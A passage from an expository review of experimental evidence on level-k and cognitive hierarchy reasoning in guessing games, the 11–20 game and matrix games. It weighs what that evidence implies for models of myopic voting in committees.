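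The sessions with p = 4/3 cannot distinguish myopic players from farsighted ones, because 100 was the best response from the second round on, both to the previous round's result and to players who had worked that out. The share of players choosing 100 rose from 16 per cent in the second round to 59 per cent in the third and 68 per cent in the fourth. Some of the others wrote that they were trying to bring the average down, or that a shared prize was too small to bother with.

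These sessions illustrate how first choices can decide where a group ends up. Everyone choosing 0 was an equilibrium too, but the players started with an average of 60 and moved up. Voting games usually have several equilibria, so first choices could also decide where a committee ends up. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that models of limited reasoning often predict people's first choices better than equilibrium does. These models also help to predict which outcome a group will settle on when that depends on how play began.

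### Larger tests

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) used the same kind of game to estimate how many players reason at each level. They assumed that each player believes everyone else is exactly one level lower, and they derived the centre and spread of choices at each higher level from those at level 0. In *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) see the results as further evidence that repeated best responses describe players better than elimination does, but they object that the estimated levels depend heavily on how confident players are of being ahead of the others.

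Their own data came mainly from three newspaper and magazine contests in 1997, all with p = 2/3. The *Financial Times* offered two return tickets to New York or Chicago and received 1,476 entries. *Expansión*, a Spanish business daily, received 3,696, and *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, a German science magazine, received 2,728. In that order, the averages were 18.91, 25.47 and 22.08, and the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7. Readers had one to two weeks to think and could consult anyone, so the experimenters had little control. Someone in Spain started a chain letter asking people to enter 100 so that he could win with a high number.

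In all three contests the most popular choices were around 33, around 22 and at the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 depending on the rules. Nagel and colleagues then added 14 smaller experiments with students, game theorists and an internet newsgroup. They used a statistical model to find where the choices clustered, rather than drawing bands in advance. For the newspaper readers, the estimated centres were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the predicted 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. This is better evidence for steps of reasoning than Nagel's original bands, because the method did not force the clusters to fall near the predicted values.

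*A Finite Mixture Analysis of Beauty-Contest Data Using Generalized Beta Distributions* (2010) fits the same choices with more flexible curves. It also finds that a starting point of 50 explains them better than a starting point of 100. The two analyses divide the players among the levels as follows, in per cent:

| Level | Laboratory students, 1999 | Laboratory students, 2010 | Newspaper readers, 1999 | Newspaper readers, 2010 | Game theorists, 1999 | Game theorists, 2010 |
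|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 50 | 27 | 30 | 11 | 21 |
| 1 | 38 | 21 | 11 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | not separate | 12 | not separate | 8 | not separate |
| Highest ("infinity") | 0 | 4 | 27 | 39 | 55 | 62 |

The claim that most people reason one or two steps fits the 86 laboratory students fairly well in the first analysis, where 56 per cent were at those levels. In the second analysis, 46 per cent were at those levels and half were at level 0, so the result depends on the choice of curve. Among the newspaper readers, only about a third were at level 1 or 2 in either analysis. Nearly as many were at level 0, and a larger group chose low numbers.

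The label "infinity" exaggerates how far that last group reasoned. In the 2010 analysis, the category includes guesses up to 20, and the newspaper readers in it guessed 6.7 on average. It may therefore include people who stopped after four or five steps, and others who found the equilibrium but deliberately chose a higher number. Only about 13 per cent of the newspaper entries were at the equilibrium.

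Readers' comments show that some people did choose higher on purpose. Nagel and colleagues randomly sampled 50 *Spektrum* readers who had described the reasoning that leads to 0. Of these, 29 chose a number above 1, mostly below 10, because they doubted that everyone else would reason so far. The other 21 chose between 0 and 1. A class of 14-year-olds in Göttingen spent two lessons on the problem. They started from their favourite numbers, realised they could keep multiplying by two-thirds, and then argued about how many other readers would notice. They settled on 0.0228623, which was much too low.

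The readers who did best had often tried the game first. Of the 21 *Spektrum* entrants who reported running a trial with friends, relatives or classmates, half chose a number between 12 and 17, the range that contained all three winning numbers, compared with 14 per cent of all entrants. The trial was in effect a poll, and they learned more about the other players from it than they could have from more steps of reasoning.

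Players also chose the equilibrium, 0, more often when they had more training or time. No one in Nagel's four laboratory sessions with p = 2/3 chose it in the first round, but about 7 per cent of Spanish undergraduates did when they had a week to decide. In groups of game theorists, the figure was between 20 and 40 per cent. These contests therefore don't give modellers a single typical depth of reasoning to apply to a committee, where members may have days to think and know each other.

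The levels also depend on what players know. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, varied how much players gained from matching one another and whether they all had the same information. Level-k models predicted choices well when everyone had the same information and matching mattered a lot, and much less well otherwise. Committee members usually know their own preferences better than each other's, so voting is often closer to the cases where the models did poorly.

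## Levels of reasoning in other games, and how they are estimated

Steps of reasoning are hard to count in Nagel's guessing game because players with different beliefs can choose the same number. Other experimenters have looked for games in which each step leads to a visibly different choice, or have fitted one model to the choices from many games. Both approaches require specifying exactly what a player at each level does.

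### The two models as formulas

Take a game with two players. Let u(a, b) be what a player earns from action a when the other player chooses b, and let Pₖ(b) be the probability that a level-k player chooses b. A level-0 player usually picks each of the m available actions with equal probability, so P₀(b) = 1/m. In the level-k model, a player at level k chooses the action a with the highest expected payoff against someone exactly one level below her:

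Σ Pₖ₋₁(b) × u(a, b), summed over every action b.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced this single opponent with a mixture. If f(h) is the share of people at level h, a level-k player believes that the share is

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)] for levels below k, and zero for level k and above.

In the model used by Camerer and colleagues, a player best responds to a mixture of people who think less than she does. She is right about their relative numbers, but she assumes that nobody thinks as far as she does. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill.

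They also needed a rule for the shares themselves, and chose the Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!

The only unknown is τ, the average number of steps. Each step requires all the calculations of the earlier steps and some more, so plausibly fewer and fewer people go on to the next. In the Poisson distribution, the ratio of people at level k to people at level k−1 is τ/k, which falls as k rises. Camerer and colleagues also estimated the share of people at each level separately, up to level 7. In four of five data sets, this improved the fit (the log likelihood) by less than 1 per cent.

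Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, their estimates of τ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Across 60 other games the median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. They suggested 1.5 for predicting behaviour in new games. At that value, the model puts 22 per cent of people at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3 and 7 per cent higher. The guessing-game estimates varied widely, however, from about zero for community-college students to 3.7 for game theorists and 4.9 for a group playing for higher stakes.

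When τ is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40 per cent of the others choose at random and 60 per cent are at level 1. In the guessing game with p = 2/3, she expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7, whereas a level-2 player in the level-k model picks 22.2.

A mix of reasoning depths can also help people coordinate. Camerer and colleagues discuss experiments in which players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with limited room. The number who enter is usually close to the number the market can hold, even though nobody communicates. In the model, this happens because deeper thinkers enter only when they expect shallower thinkers to leave room.

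Something similar happens in the seven-member hiring committee, where Cole wins if everyone reasons to the same depth. Suppose that level-0 members vote sincerely, that τ is 1.5, and that Ames's and Burke's supporters rate their second choice halfway between their favourite and Cole. Those at level 1 switch to their second choice, which is the myopic best response to sincere ballots. Those at level 2 and above stay with their favourite because they think others are likely enough to switch. Each of Cole's four opponents therefore has about a one-in-three chance of switching, and the chance that Ames or Burke gets the three votes needed to beat Cole is about 59 per cent.

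### Matrix games and two-person guessing games

Stahl and Wilson used matrix games, in which each player chooses one of three actions and a table shows what both players earn from every combination. A level-1 player assumes the other player is equally likely to choose any of the three actions, and picks the action with the highest average payoff. A level-2 player works out which action a level-1 opponent would pick and chooses the best reply to it. Wright and Leyton-Brown count 400 choices in ten games from Stahl and Wilson's 1994 experiment and 576 in twelve games from the 1995 experiment. That corresponds to 40 and 48 players, each playing every game once.

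Stahl and Wilson's two experiments gave quite different results. In 1994 they put nobody at level 0, although Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, point out that the published shares add up to more than 100 per cent. In 1995 they put about 17 per cent of players at level 0, 21 per cent at level 1 and only 2 per cent at level 2, while another 17 per cent played the Nash equilibrium. The largest group, about 43 per cent, were "worldly" players, who best respond to a mixture of lower-level and equilibrium players. These players think about how other people reason, so the 1995 experiment is poor evidence for the claim that hardly anyone does.

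Camerer and colleagues later fitted their own model to nine of the twelve games and estimated τ at 1.54. In the three games they left out, many players chose the equilibrium action even though no number of reasoning steps from random play leads to it.

With only three actions, a player can easily match a given level by accident. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) reduced this problem with two-person guessing games in which each player had between 200 and 800 possible guesses. Each player had her own range and earned more the closer she came to her own target, a multiple of her partner's guess. For example, suppose one player must guess between 100 and 500 and aims for 0.7 times her partner's guess, while he must guess between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.3 times hers. At level 1 she expects him to guess 600, the middle of his range, so she guesses 420. At level 2 she expects him to assume she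 will guess 300, the middle of her range, and to guess 390, so she guesses 273. At level 3 she guesses 382.

In the main experiment, 88 people played 16 such games without seeing the results between games. Of these, 43 matched one type's guesses exactly in at least seven games. Twenty of them were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight played the equilibrium. A player is unlikely to match that many exact guesses by luck, so this is some of the best evidence that people reason in steps. But these 43 are only about half of the players, and the 20 at level 1 are less than a quarter.

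### The 11–20 game

In *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game in which levels of reasoning are easy to identify. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a 20-shekel bonus.

The natural starting point is 20, the most money a player can be sure of. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on, so each step only requires subtracting one. The game also avoids several problems that make other experiments hard to interpret. A request for 19 is the best reply to both 20 and random play, so it counts as level 1 under either starting point. No request is dominated, and there is no equilibrium in which both players choose a definite number. Winning the bonus takes nothing from the other player, so kindness is unlikely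 to affect the choice.

Arad and Rubinstein gave the basic game to 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Another 72 played a "cycle" version, in which a player who asked for 20 won the bonus if the other asked for 11. The table shows the percentage who made each request and the percentages in the equilibrium, where players randomise.

| Request | Level, starting from 20 | Equilibrium | Basic game | Cycle version |
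|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 47 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 22 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 10 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 to 15 | 5 or more | 25 | 14 | 3 |

After choosing, the students wrote down their reasons. Nearly all of those who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described the matching number of steps. Those who asked for 12 to 16 usually said they had guessed, and only one described 16 as the result of a fourth step, so the low requests are not evidence of very deep reasoning.

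Few people went beyond three steps, even though each step was trivial. But in the basic game, 62 per cent of players took two or three steps and only 12 per cent took one. These students were mostly considering what the other player expected them to do, which a myopic voter never does.

Players who stopped at two steps would have earned more by going further. Against the requests people actually made, the two-step request of 18 shekels earned an average of 20.4, while a request of 17 earned 23 and a request of 16 earned 22.4. In Nagel's first round, however, going beyond two steps would have moved most players further from the target.

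In the cycle version, nearly half the players stopped at level 1, although the game differed only in giving them a small extra reason to ask for 20. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that players saw 20 had become easier to justify and so expected more people to choose it. This version may be the better guide to voting, because voting sincerely is also an attractive starting point. Many committee members might reason only one step because they expect their colleagues to vote sincerely.

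In another version, everyone who asked for less than 20 gave up three shekels, so each further step of reasoning cost nothing extra. Players did not reason further in that version either. Arad and Rubinstein think the basic game gives an upper bound on how deeply similar students reason in other one-shot games, since few games make the steps so easy. They connect the limit to psychologists' findings that most people lose track of a sentence with four or more nested clauses about what one person thinks another is thinking.

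Lindner and Sutter (2013) repeated the game and added a version with time pressure. They also found shallow reasoning, which changed little when people played several times, but choices moved closer to the equilibrium percentages under time pressure. Hurried players are unlikely to be calculating an equilibrium, so Lindner and Sutter suggest that they chose by intuition and felt less drawn to the high numbers. Because the equilibrium gives half its weight to 15 and 16, a population that guesses more can look as if it is reasoning more deeply, so the game would be much less informative without the students' explanations.

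In *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) also replicated the original results. They then used choices in the basic game to predict behaviour in five very similar games. The most accurate models allowed players to make mistakes and to expect mistakes from each other. Knowing how many steps players reason in one game is therefore not enough to predict their choices in another, even when the two games are nearly the same.

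### Predicting choices in games the model has not seen

Most studies choose the levels that best fit choices people have already made. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit those choices well and still predict poorly in a new game. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore compared models by how well they predicted choices not used to fit them. Their 2017 paper pools ten earlier experiments, including both of Stahl and Wilson's, covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices.

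They divided the games at random into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them, and calculated the probability that it gave to the actual choices in the tenth. They tested on each part in turn and repeated the procedure with ten random divisions. Testing on separate data mattered because a model's rank on the data used to fit it matched its rank on the test data only 45 per cent of the time. Their 2010 paper used 75 games and 6,974 choices, and divided individual choices instead of games. A model could therefore be fitted to some people's choices in a game and tested on other people's choices in the same game, which is easier.

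The best models combined levels of reasoning with a **quantal** best response, in which players make mistakes but make costly ones less often. A player whose expected payoff from action a is u(a) chooses it with probability

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(a′)), summed over every available action a′.

When λ is zero, a player chooses at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. In the 2017 paper's preferred model, λ is 0.20, with payoffs in cents. At that value, she chooses the better of two actions 88 per cent of the time if it pays ten cents more than the other, but only 55 per cent of the time if it pays one cent more.

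Nash equilibrium predicted choices poorly in these tests. In 82 per cent of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added random mistakes to the equilibrium, it fitted the data best with well over half of the choices treated as mistakes.

Quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, predicted best among the existing models. It made the choices in a test set about 10^109 times as likely as random guessing did. Each test set contained roughly 1,400 choices, so the improvement per choice was small. In a game with three actions, it amounts to giving the action a player took a probability of about 40 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. These models describe a population's tendencies but are not much help in predicting a particular person's choice.

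Wright and Leyton-Brown also tried a version in which nobody goes beyond level 1. Its score fell to 10^87, which reduces the advantage over guessing by about a fifth on a logarithmic scale. Adding a third level to the original model improved its score only modestly, to 10^113. In this large collection of games, leaving out players who take a second step therefore worsens the model much more than leaving out those who take a third. This matters for the defence of myopia because players begin to anticipate other people's responses at the second step.

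### What the 2010 paper supports

Bannikova and colleagues cite Wright and Leyton-Brown's 2010 paper for the claim that a large proportion of people are myopic, but the paper doesn't discuss myopia or voting. The large proportions it reports are of players at level 0, who choose at random. They make up 61 per cent of players in the level-k model and 54 per cent in the quantal version. A myopic voter chooses the best reply to the other ballots, so she isn't at level 0 in this sense.

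Level 1 is a closer match to the myopic voter, but the 2010 estimates put only 39 or 46 per cent of people at levels 1 and 2 combined. The match is also loose. A level-1 player in these games best responds to random play, which in a plurality vote means voting sincerely. As in Nagel's first round, players also had no earlier result to respond to.

The paper better supports a more modest claim, that few people reason beyond two steps. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added levels 3 and 4 to the level-k model, its predictions improved only slightly. On this evidence, a voting model could reasonably leave out voters who reason four steps ahead, but it would still need to include those who reason two steps ahead.

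The 2010 shares of level-0 players were also unusually high. Wright and Leyton-Brown attribute this to their method, which fits all the choices at once. Earlier studies assigned each person the level that best explained her whole series of choices, so an occasional odd choice didn't count as random play. With more data and the stricter test of 2017, the quantal level-k model put 32 per cent of people at level 0, 42 per cent at level 1 and 26 per cent at level 2. The ordinary level-k model put 18 per cent at level 0, but any figure from 1 to 42 per cent was plausible, because the model cannot distinguish random play from a mistake by someone who was thinking.

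The 2017 paper also re-estimated τ in Camerer and colleagues' model at between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the recommended 1.5, though its introduction gives a lower range of 0.51 to 0.59. In the four games with more than five actions, the estimate was lower still, at 0.22. This suggests that the low estimates don't arise just because games with three actions leave no room to detect deeper reasoning.

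Some evidence for level-0 players comes from people's written arguments rather than from fitting a model to their choices. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) had pairs of teammates in a guessing game send each other one written message arguing for a choice. From the messages alone, the researchers judged between 20 and 42 per cent of people to be at level 0. They found that these people did not choose uniformly at random.

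### Replacing random play

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, looked for a better description of level-0 players, who do not reason about others. They considered simple rules that do not require predicting what the other player will do. The best combination used four: choose the action with the highest possible payoff, the one with the best worst case, the one that could lead to the most equal outcome, or the one that would give the highest payoff if both players chose it. The equality rule had the most weight. Using this combination as level 0 improved the predictions of the level-k model, the cognitive hierarchy model and its quantal version.

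They improved the predictions again by adding graded versions of the four rules, which score each action by how well it meets the rule instead of only picking out the best one. The estimated share of level-0 players rose with each improvement, from 32 per cent with random play to 37 per cent with four rules and 58 per cent with eight. The last figure may be too high, because an action whose best and worst payoffs are both good often has a high average payoff too. Some of the players counted as level 0 may therefore be comparing average payoffs, as level-1 players do.

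The table compares the estimates, in per cent. Apart from the quantal level-k figures, the shares follow from the Poisson formula.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5, Camerer and colleagues | 22 | 33 | 25 | 19 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 0.73, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2017 | 48 | 35 | 13 | 4 |
| Quantal level-k, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2017 | 32 | 42 | 26 | not in the model |
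| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.12, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2017 | 33 | 37 | 20 | 10 |
| The same with four level-0 rules, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2019 | 37 | 37 | 18 | 8 |
| The same with eight level-0 rules, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2019 | 58 | 32 | 9 | 2 |

The share of people at level 0 varies widely, but the share at level 1 stays between 32 and 42 per cent. If level 0 voters are assumed to vote sincerely, level 1 voters cast the myopic ballot, so these figures imply that a minority of voters would cast it. If level 0 voters are assumed to vote at random, level 2 voters cast the myopic ballot, and they are a smaller minority of 9 to 26 per cent.

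The 2019 results fit a sincere level 0 better than a random one. People who do not think about others still seem to choose for reasons, and an obvious choice in an election is to vote for one's favourite. The rule about both players doing the same closely resembles sincere voting, since a voter who imagines everyone copying her ballot will name the candidate she likes best. For the hiring committee, the results suggest that between a third and a little over half of the members would vote for their favourites whatever the tally, and a model in which every member responds to the tally leaves these people out.

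### Levels in a repeated game

In all of these games people chose once, so nobody could react to anyone else's choice. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player's main concern is how the other will react. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so the other player might punish a defection later.

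The 394 Purdue University students played 25 of these repeated games with changing partners. At the start of each game, they chose a strategy for the whole game from a list of ten, which included always defecting and tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move). In the first and last games, they also said how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy. The researchers needed to know these beliefs because a player who always defects might think the others are choosing at random, or might expect them to defect.

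Gill and Rosokha counted a student as level 1 if she thought the ten strategies were about equally likely and chose a strategy that did well against that mixture. A level-2 student expected the others to choose like level-1 players and chose a strategy that did well against them. They set the margin for error to maximise the number of students who fitted exactly one of the two levels. They did not try to identify higher levels.

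| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Some students fitted both levels. When these students were classified by the level that better matched their beliefs, the share at level 1 fell from 41.6 per cent in the first game to 28.9 per cent in the last, while the share at level 2 rose from 27.7 to 37.1 per cent. So reasoning became deeper with experience. Nagel did not find this over four rounds of a guessing game. Members of a committee that votes every month might also come to reason more deeply.

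The level-1 students also show why shallow reasoning need not be myopic. A myopic player takes the partner's current move as given and always defects. A level-1 student took only one step of reasoning about which strategies others would choose, but she was replying to a mixture that included several strategies that punish defection, so her best choice depended on how partners would react. When mutual cooperation paid most, almost all the level-1 students in the first game chose strategies that began by cooperating, and none chose always to defect. This is partly built into the classification, since students counted as level 1 only if they chose a strategy that did well against the mixture. Choosing a complete plan from a list may also have encouraged them to think about reactions.

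## Whether shallow play reflects ability or beliefs about others

Experimenters usually infer how far people reason from their choices, but a choice also depends on what a player expects the others to do. In the guessing game, someone who can reason all the way to 0 will still choose like a two-step thinker if she expects everyone else to take one step.

The difference matters for voting. Suppose an Ames supporter on the hiring committee can think three steps ahead but believes her colleagues will all vote for their favourites. She moves to Burke, as a myopic voter would. If she learns that Burke's supporters have sat on many such committees, she may expect them to switch to Ames, and stay with Ames herself. A member who can think only one step ahead would vote for Burke either way. If most people have such a limit, a modeller can treat them as myopic in any group, but if they are mostly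 responding to what they expect of others, the myopic model may work among strangers and fail among colleagues.

### A game in which expectations do not matter

Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, separated ability from beliefs about others with a two-person guessing game, in which the player closer to two-thirds of the average wins. The lower number always wins, because the average is midway between the two numbers and two-thirds of it is closer to the lower one. If the players choose 20 and 50, for example, the target is 23.3. A player who chooses 0 therefore wins or ties whatever the other does. Someone who understands this has no reason to choose anything else, whatever she believes about her opponent's ability.

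At Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, 132 first-year students with no training in game theory played this game in fixed pairs for ten rounds. In the first round, only 13 chose 0, and 28 chose a number above 50. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that people who choose high numbers in larger groups do so mostly because their own reasoning is limited, not because they are allowing for the limits of others.

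That conclusion is a little too strong, because a player can fail to notice that the lower number always wins and still be able to think about what her opponent expects. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, gave 72 students two versions of the two-person game, and only 16 chose 0 in either. Yet 59 of the 72 found a best response in a nine-player version that showed them the other eight numbers and let them use a calculator, so most could respond well once they knew what the others had chosen. A voter who has just heard the tally is in much the same position, with easier arithmetic to do.

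Grosskopf and Nagel also varied what players learned after each round. By the tenth round, 74 per cent of those who saw their opponent's number chose 0. About a quarter chose 0 in each of the other two groups, one of which learned only whether they had won and the other nothing. One player who had tied at 1 wrote that he would choose 1 again because the other player would too. His opponent wrote that they would both now choose 0. The player who stayed at 1 expected no change, as a myopic voter does, but did not notice that if he was right, 0 would win outright.

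Many players did less than a myopic best response requires. Players who saw their opponent's number lost a round 124 times. In the next round, they played a best response to the number that had just beaten them only 44 times, by going below it or, if it was 0, matching it. Another 48 times, they lowered their number but stayed above the one that had beaten them. A model of myopic voters can therefore be wrong either because people do less than it assumes or because they do more.

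After their ten rounds in pairs, the students played in groups of 10 to 18, where 0 is usually too low. Those who had seen their opponents' numbers now chose higher ones, as players would if they understood both games but doubted that the others did. However, most of another 36 students, who played the games in the opposite order, also raised their numbers when they moved from the group to pairs, where a higher number can never help. Grosskopf and Nagel attribute both increases to students starting afresh in a new game. Only a minority behaved as if they understood both games but doubted others. Eight of 34 students went from 0 in pairs to a higher number in the group, and six of 36 dropped to 0 when they moved from the group to pairs.

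### Changing the opponents and the stakes

If players adjust to what they expect of others, their choices should change when their opponents do. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues (2012) in which people playing the guessing game chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's own experiment, the same students played a three-person game with p = 2/3 against two other students, and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice fell from 29 to 23, and the share choosing 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent.

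Some of this change may be due to practice, because the game against the chatbots always came later. In three of the four sessions, the students had played several other versions before they played this one against people. In those sessions the average fell by only four points, which could easily be chance. A lower number also doesn't always mean deeper reasoning. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the chatbots, six expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0, but four expected them to cooperate so that everyone shared the prize.

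People do not adjust in every game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, gave 116 students at Ohio State University quizzes, including an IQ test, and then ten games. In each game the students chose once against a random opponent, once against the person with the highest quiz score and once against the person with the lowest.

Four of the ten games were "undercutting" games. In one of them, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking exactly one less if the other picks 2, 3 or 4, or by picking 4 if the other picks 5 or more. A level-1 player picks 4, a level-2 player picks 3 and a level-3 player picks 2. Fewer students played at levels 1 and 2 against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer, and more picked the equilibrium number, 1. Students at level 1 were less likely to change level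 with the opponent than those at levels 2 and 3, as one would expect if many of them could not reason any further. The other six were two-person guessing games that Costa-Gomes and Crawford had used, and in these the students' levels hardly changed with the opponent.

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, put ability and beliefs into one model. A player takes another step of reasoning only if it seems worth the effort. If c(k) is the cost of the kth step and v(k) is its value, she stops at the first k for which

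c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k+1) > v(k+1).

The cost depends on the person and on how hard the game is to understand. The value depends on how much the players' choices affect the payoffs. The stopping point is the player's limit, but she may play at a lower level. She responds to the number of steps she expects of her opponent, and she cannot imagine him going further than one step short of her own limit. She therefore plays at level

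1 + min(her limit − 1, the number of steps she expects him to take).

A player who can reason at most four steps and expects her opponent to reason only one plays at level 2. If she thinks he can reason six steps, she plays at level 4, because she can follow his reasoning only as far as the third. A bigger prize for her alone may raise her limit, but it will not change how she plays against the weaker opponent, because she could already reason further than she needed to. A bigger prize for him can change how she plays, because she may expect him to think harder. A player who spots the pattern after a few steps may also find the remaining steps easier and reason all the way to the end.

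Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a version of the 11–20 game, in which undercutting the other player by one earns a bonus. They grouped students by degree course or test score, and varied the opponent's group and the size of the bonus. Students reasoned further when the bonus was larger and when they thought their opponent was more sophisticated. The opponent's group mattered more when the bonus was small.

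The players' beliefs about each other's beliefs could also have affected these results, since a student might choose differently if she thought her opponent underestimated her. In some treatments, she therefore played against a number that a student in the other group had chosen when playing someone from his own group, so that his choice did not depend on what he thought of her group. The results of these treatments also fitted the model.

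A level measured with one prize and one kind of opponent is therefore a poor guide to behaviour when the prize or the opponents differ. In a national election, a single ballot hardly ever changes the result, so on this model a voter has little reason to take even one step of reasoning. Members of a seven-person hiring committee have much more to gain by thinking ahead. Levels measured in a laboratory game with a small prize could be too high for the election and too low for the committee.

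Experiments can also directly measure what people expect of others. Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, had 40 people play 11 games similar to the 11–20 game. In one, two players each picked a number from 1 to 14 and earned that many points. A player earned 100 more if her number was exactly three below the other's, and 35 more if the numbers were the same. Starting from 14, successive steps of reasoning lead to 11, 8, 5 and then 2.

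Another 81 people predicted how 20 of these players had chosen, and were paid more for closer predictions. Of these predictors, 48 per cent expected to find players at every step up to some highest one. A predictor who thought that some players had chosen 5, for instance, also thought that others had chosen 14, 11 and 8. To expect anyone to reach 5 by this reasoning, a predictor has to work out three steps herself. These beliefs fit the cognitive hierarchy model better than the level-k model. A committee member with such beliefs would resemble Elkind and colleagues' level-2 voter, who allows for both sincere colleagues and colleagues who switch.

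### Following people's reasoning as they choose

A player may reason many steps ahead and then turn back because she doubts that the others will reason as far. In *More than Meets the Eye*, Müller and Schwieren (2011) looked for signs of this in the eye movements of 39 students in Heidelberg. The students played six rounds of the guessing game, each with a different p, while looking at a line marked from 0 to 100. Their choices alone suggested that they reasoned very little, since half were closest to level 0 and a third to level 1. But in 21 per cent of decisions, the student's eyes moved down the line in steps and then back up to a higher number, which the student chose. This happened in 33 per cent of the choices that looked like level 1.

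Müller and Schwieren conclude that people reason in a more sophisticated way than the numbers they choose suggest, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. A student can look at a number on a line without considering it, and the equipment could only show which multiple of ten a student was looking near. Of the 50 decisions with this pattern, 47 came in the first two rounds, when p was 0.125 and then 0.2. With p = 0.125, one step from 50 leads to 6.25 and two steps lead to 0.8, so a small eye movement can look like an extra step. In addition, about two-thirds of all choices in those rounds were above 100 × p, and no belief about the other players can justify a number that high.

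Written arguments are easier to interpret. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, used 72 people at the University of Virginia to repeat Burchardi and Penczynski's experiment, in which teammates send each other messages. Each message came with a suggested number. Both teammates then made a final choice, and a computer picked one of the two to count for the team. The message was a player's only way to influence her teammate, so she had reason to explain her thinking. Research assistants recorded the fewest steps of reasoning each message could represent, then considered the suggested number as well and recorded the most.

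| Steps of reasoning, p = 2/3 | People, by the lowest estimate | People, by the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 15 |
| 1 | 31 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Unclear | 12 | 8 |

Only three of the 72 identified 0 as the equilibrium. If many had reasoned to 0 and then chosen a higher number, more of them would probably have mentioned it to the teammate they were trying to persuade. This supports the view that most players in a laboratory stop reasoning after a step or two. Most of the *Spektrum* readers who explained how to get to 0 did choose a higher number, but they had much longer to think. A hiring committee that has discussed the candidates for a month may be more like those readers than like students who decide within minutes.

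### Whether a level carries over to another game

A modeller can use levels from a guessing game to predict how particular people will vote only if those people reason to a similar depth in both settings. Georganas and colleagues tested whether their students reasoned to a similar depth across the ten games. They estimated each student's level in every game against a random opponent and compared these levels between games in the same family. They also estimated one level per student for each family so that they could compare the two families.

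| | Between undercutting games | Between guessing games | Between the two families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at the same level in both | 57.6% | 34.7% | 27.3% |
| Expected if levels were random | 26.3% | 31.1% | 29.4% |
| Reversals of order for each order kept | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.10 |

The bottom row compares pairs of students. The student with the higher level in one game may also have the higher level in the next, or the order may reverse. If levels were random, the order would reverse as often as it held, and the ratio would be 1. The order usually held within the undercutting games. Within the guessing games it was nearly random, and between the two families of games it reversed slightly more often than it held.

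In the four undercutting games, 39 per cent of students were at the same level every time, which is good evidence that some people reason to a steady depth in similar games. But only 6 per cent were at the same level in all six guessing games. If a person's level does not carry over from an undercutting game to a guessing game, there is little reason to expect it to carry over from a guessing game to a vote. The quizzes did not predict levels well either.

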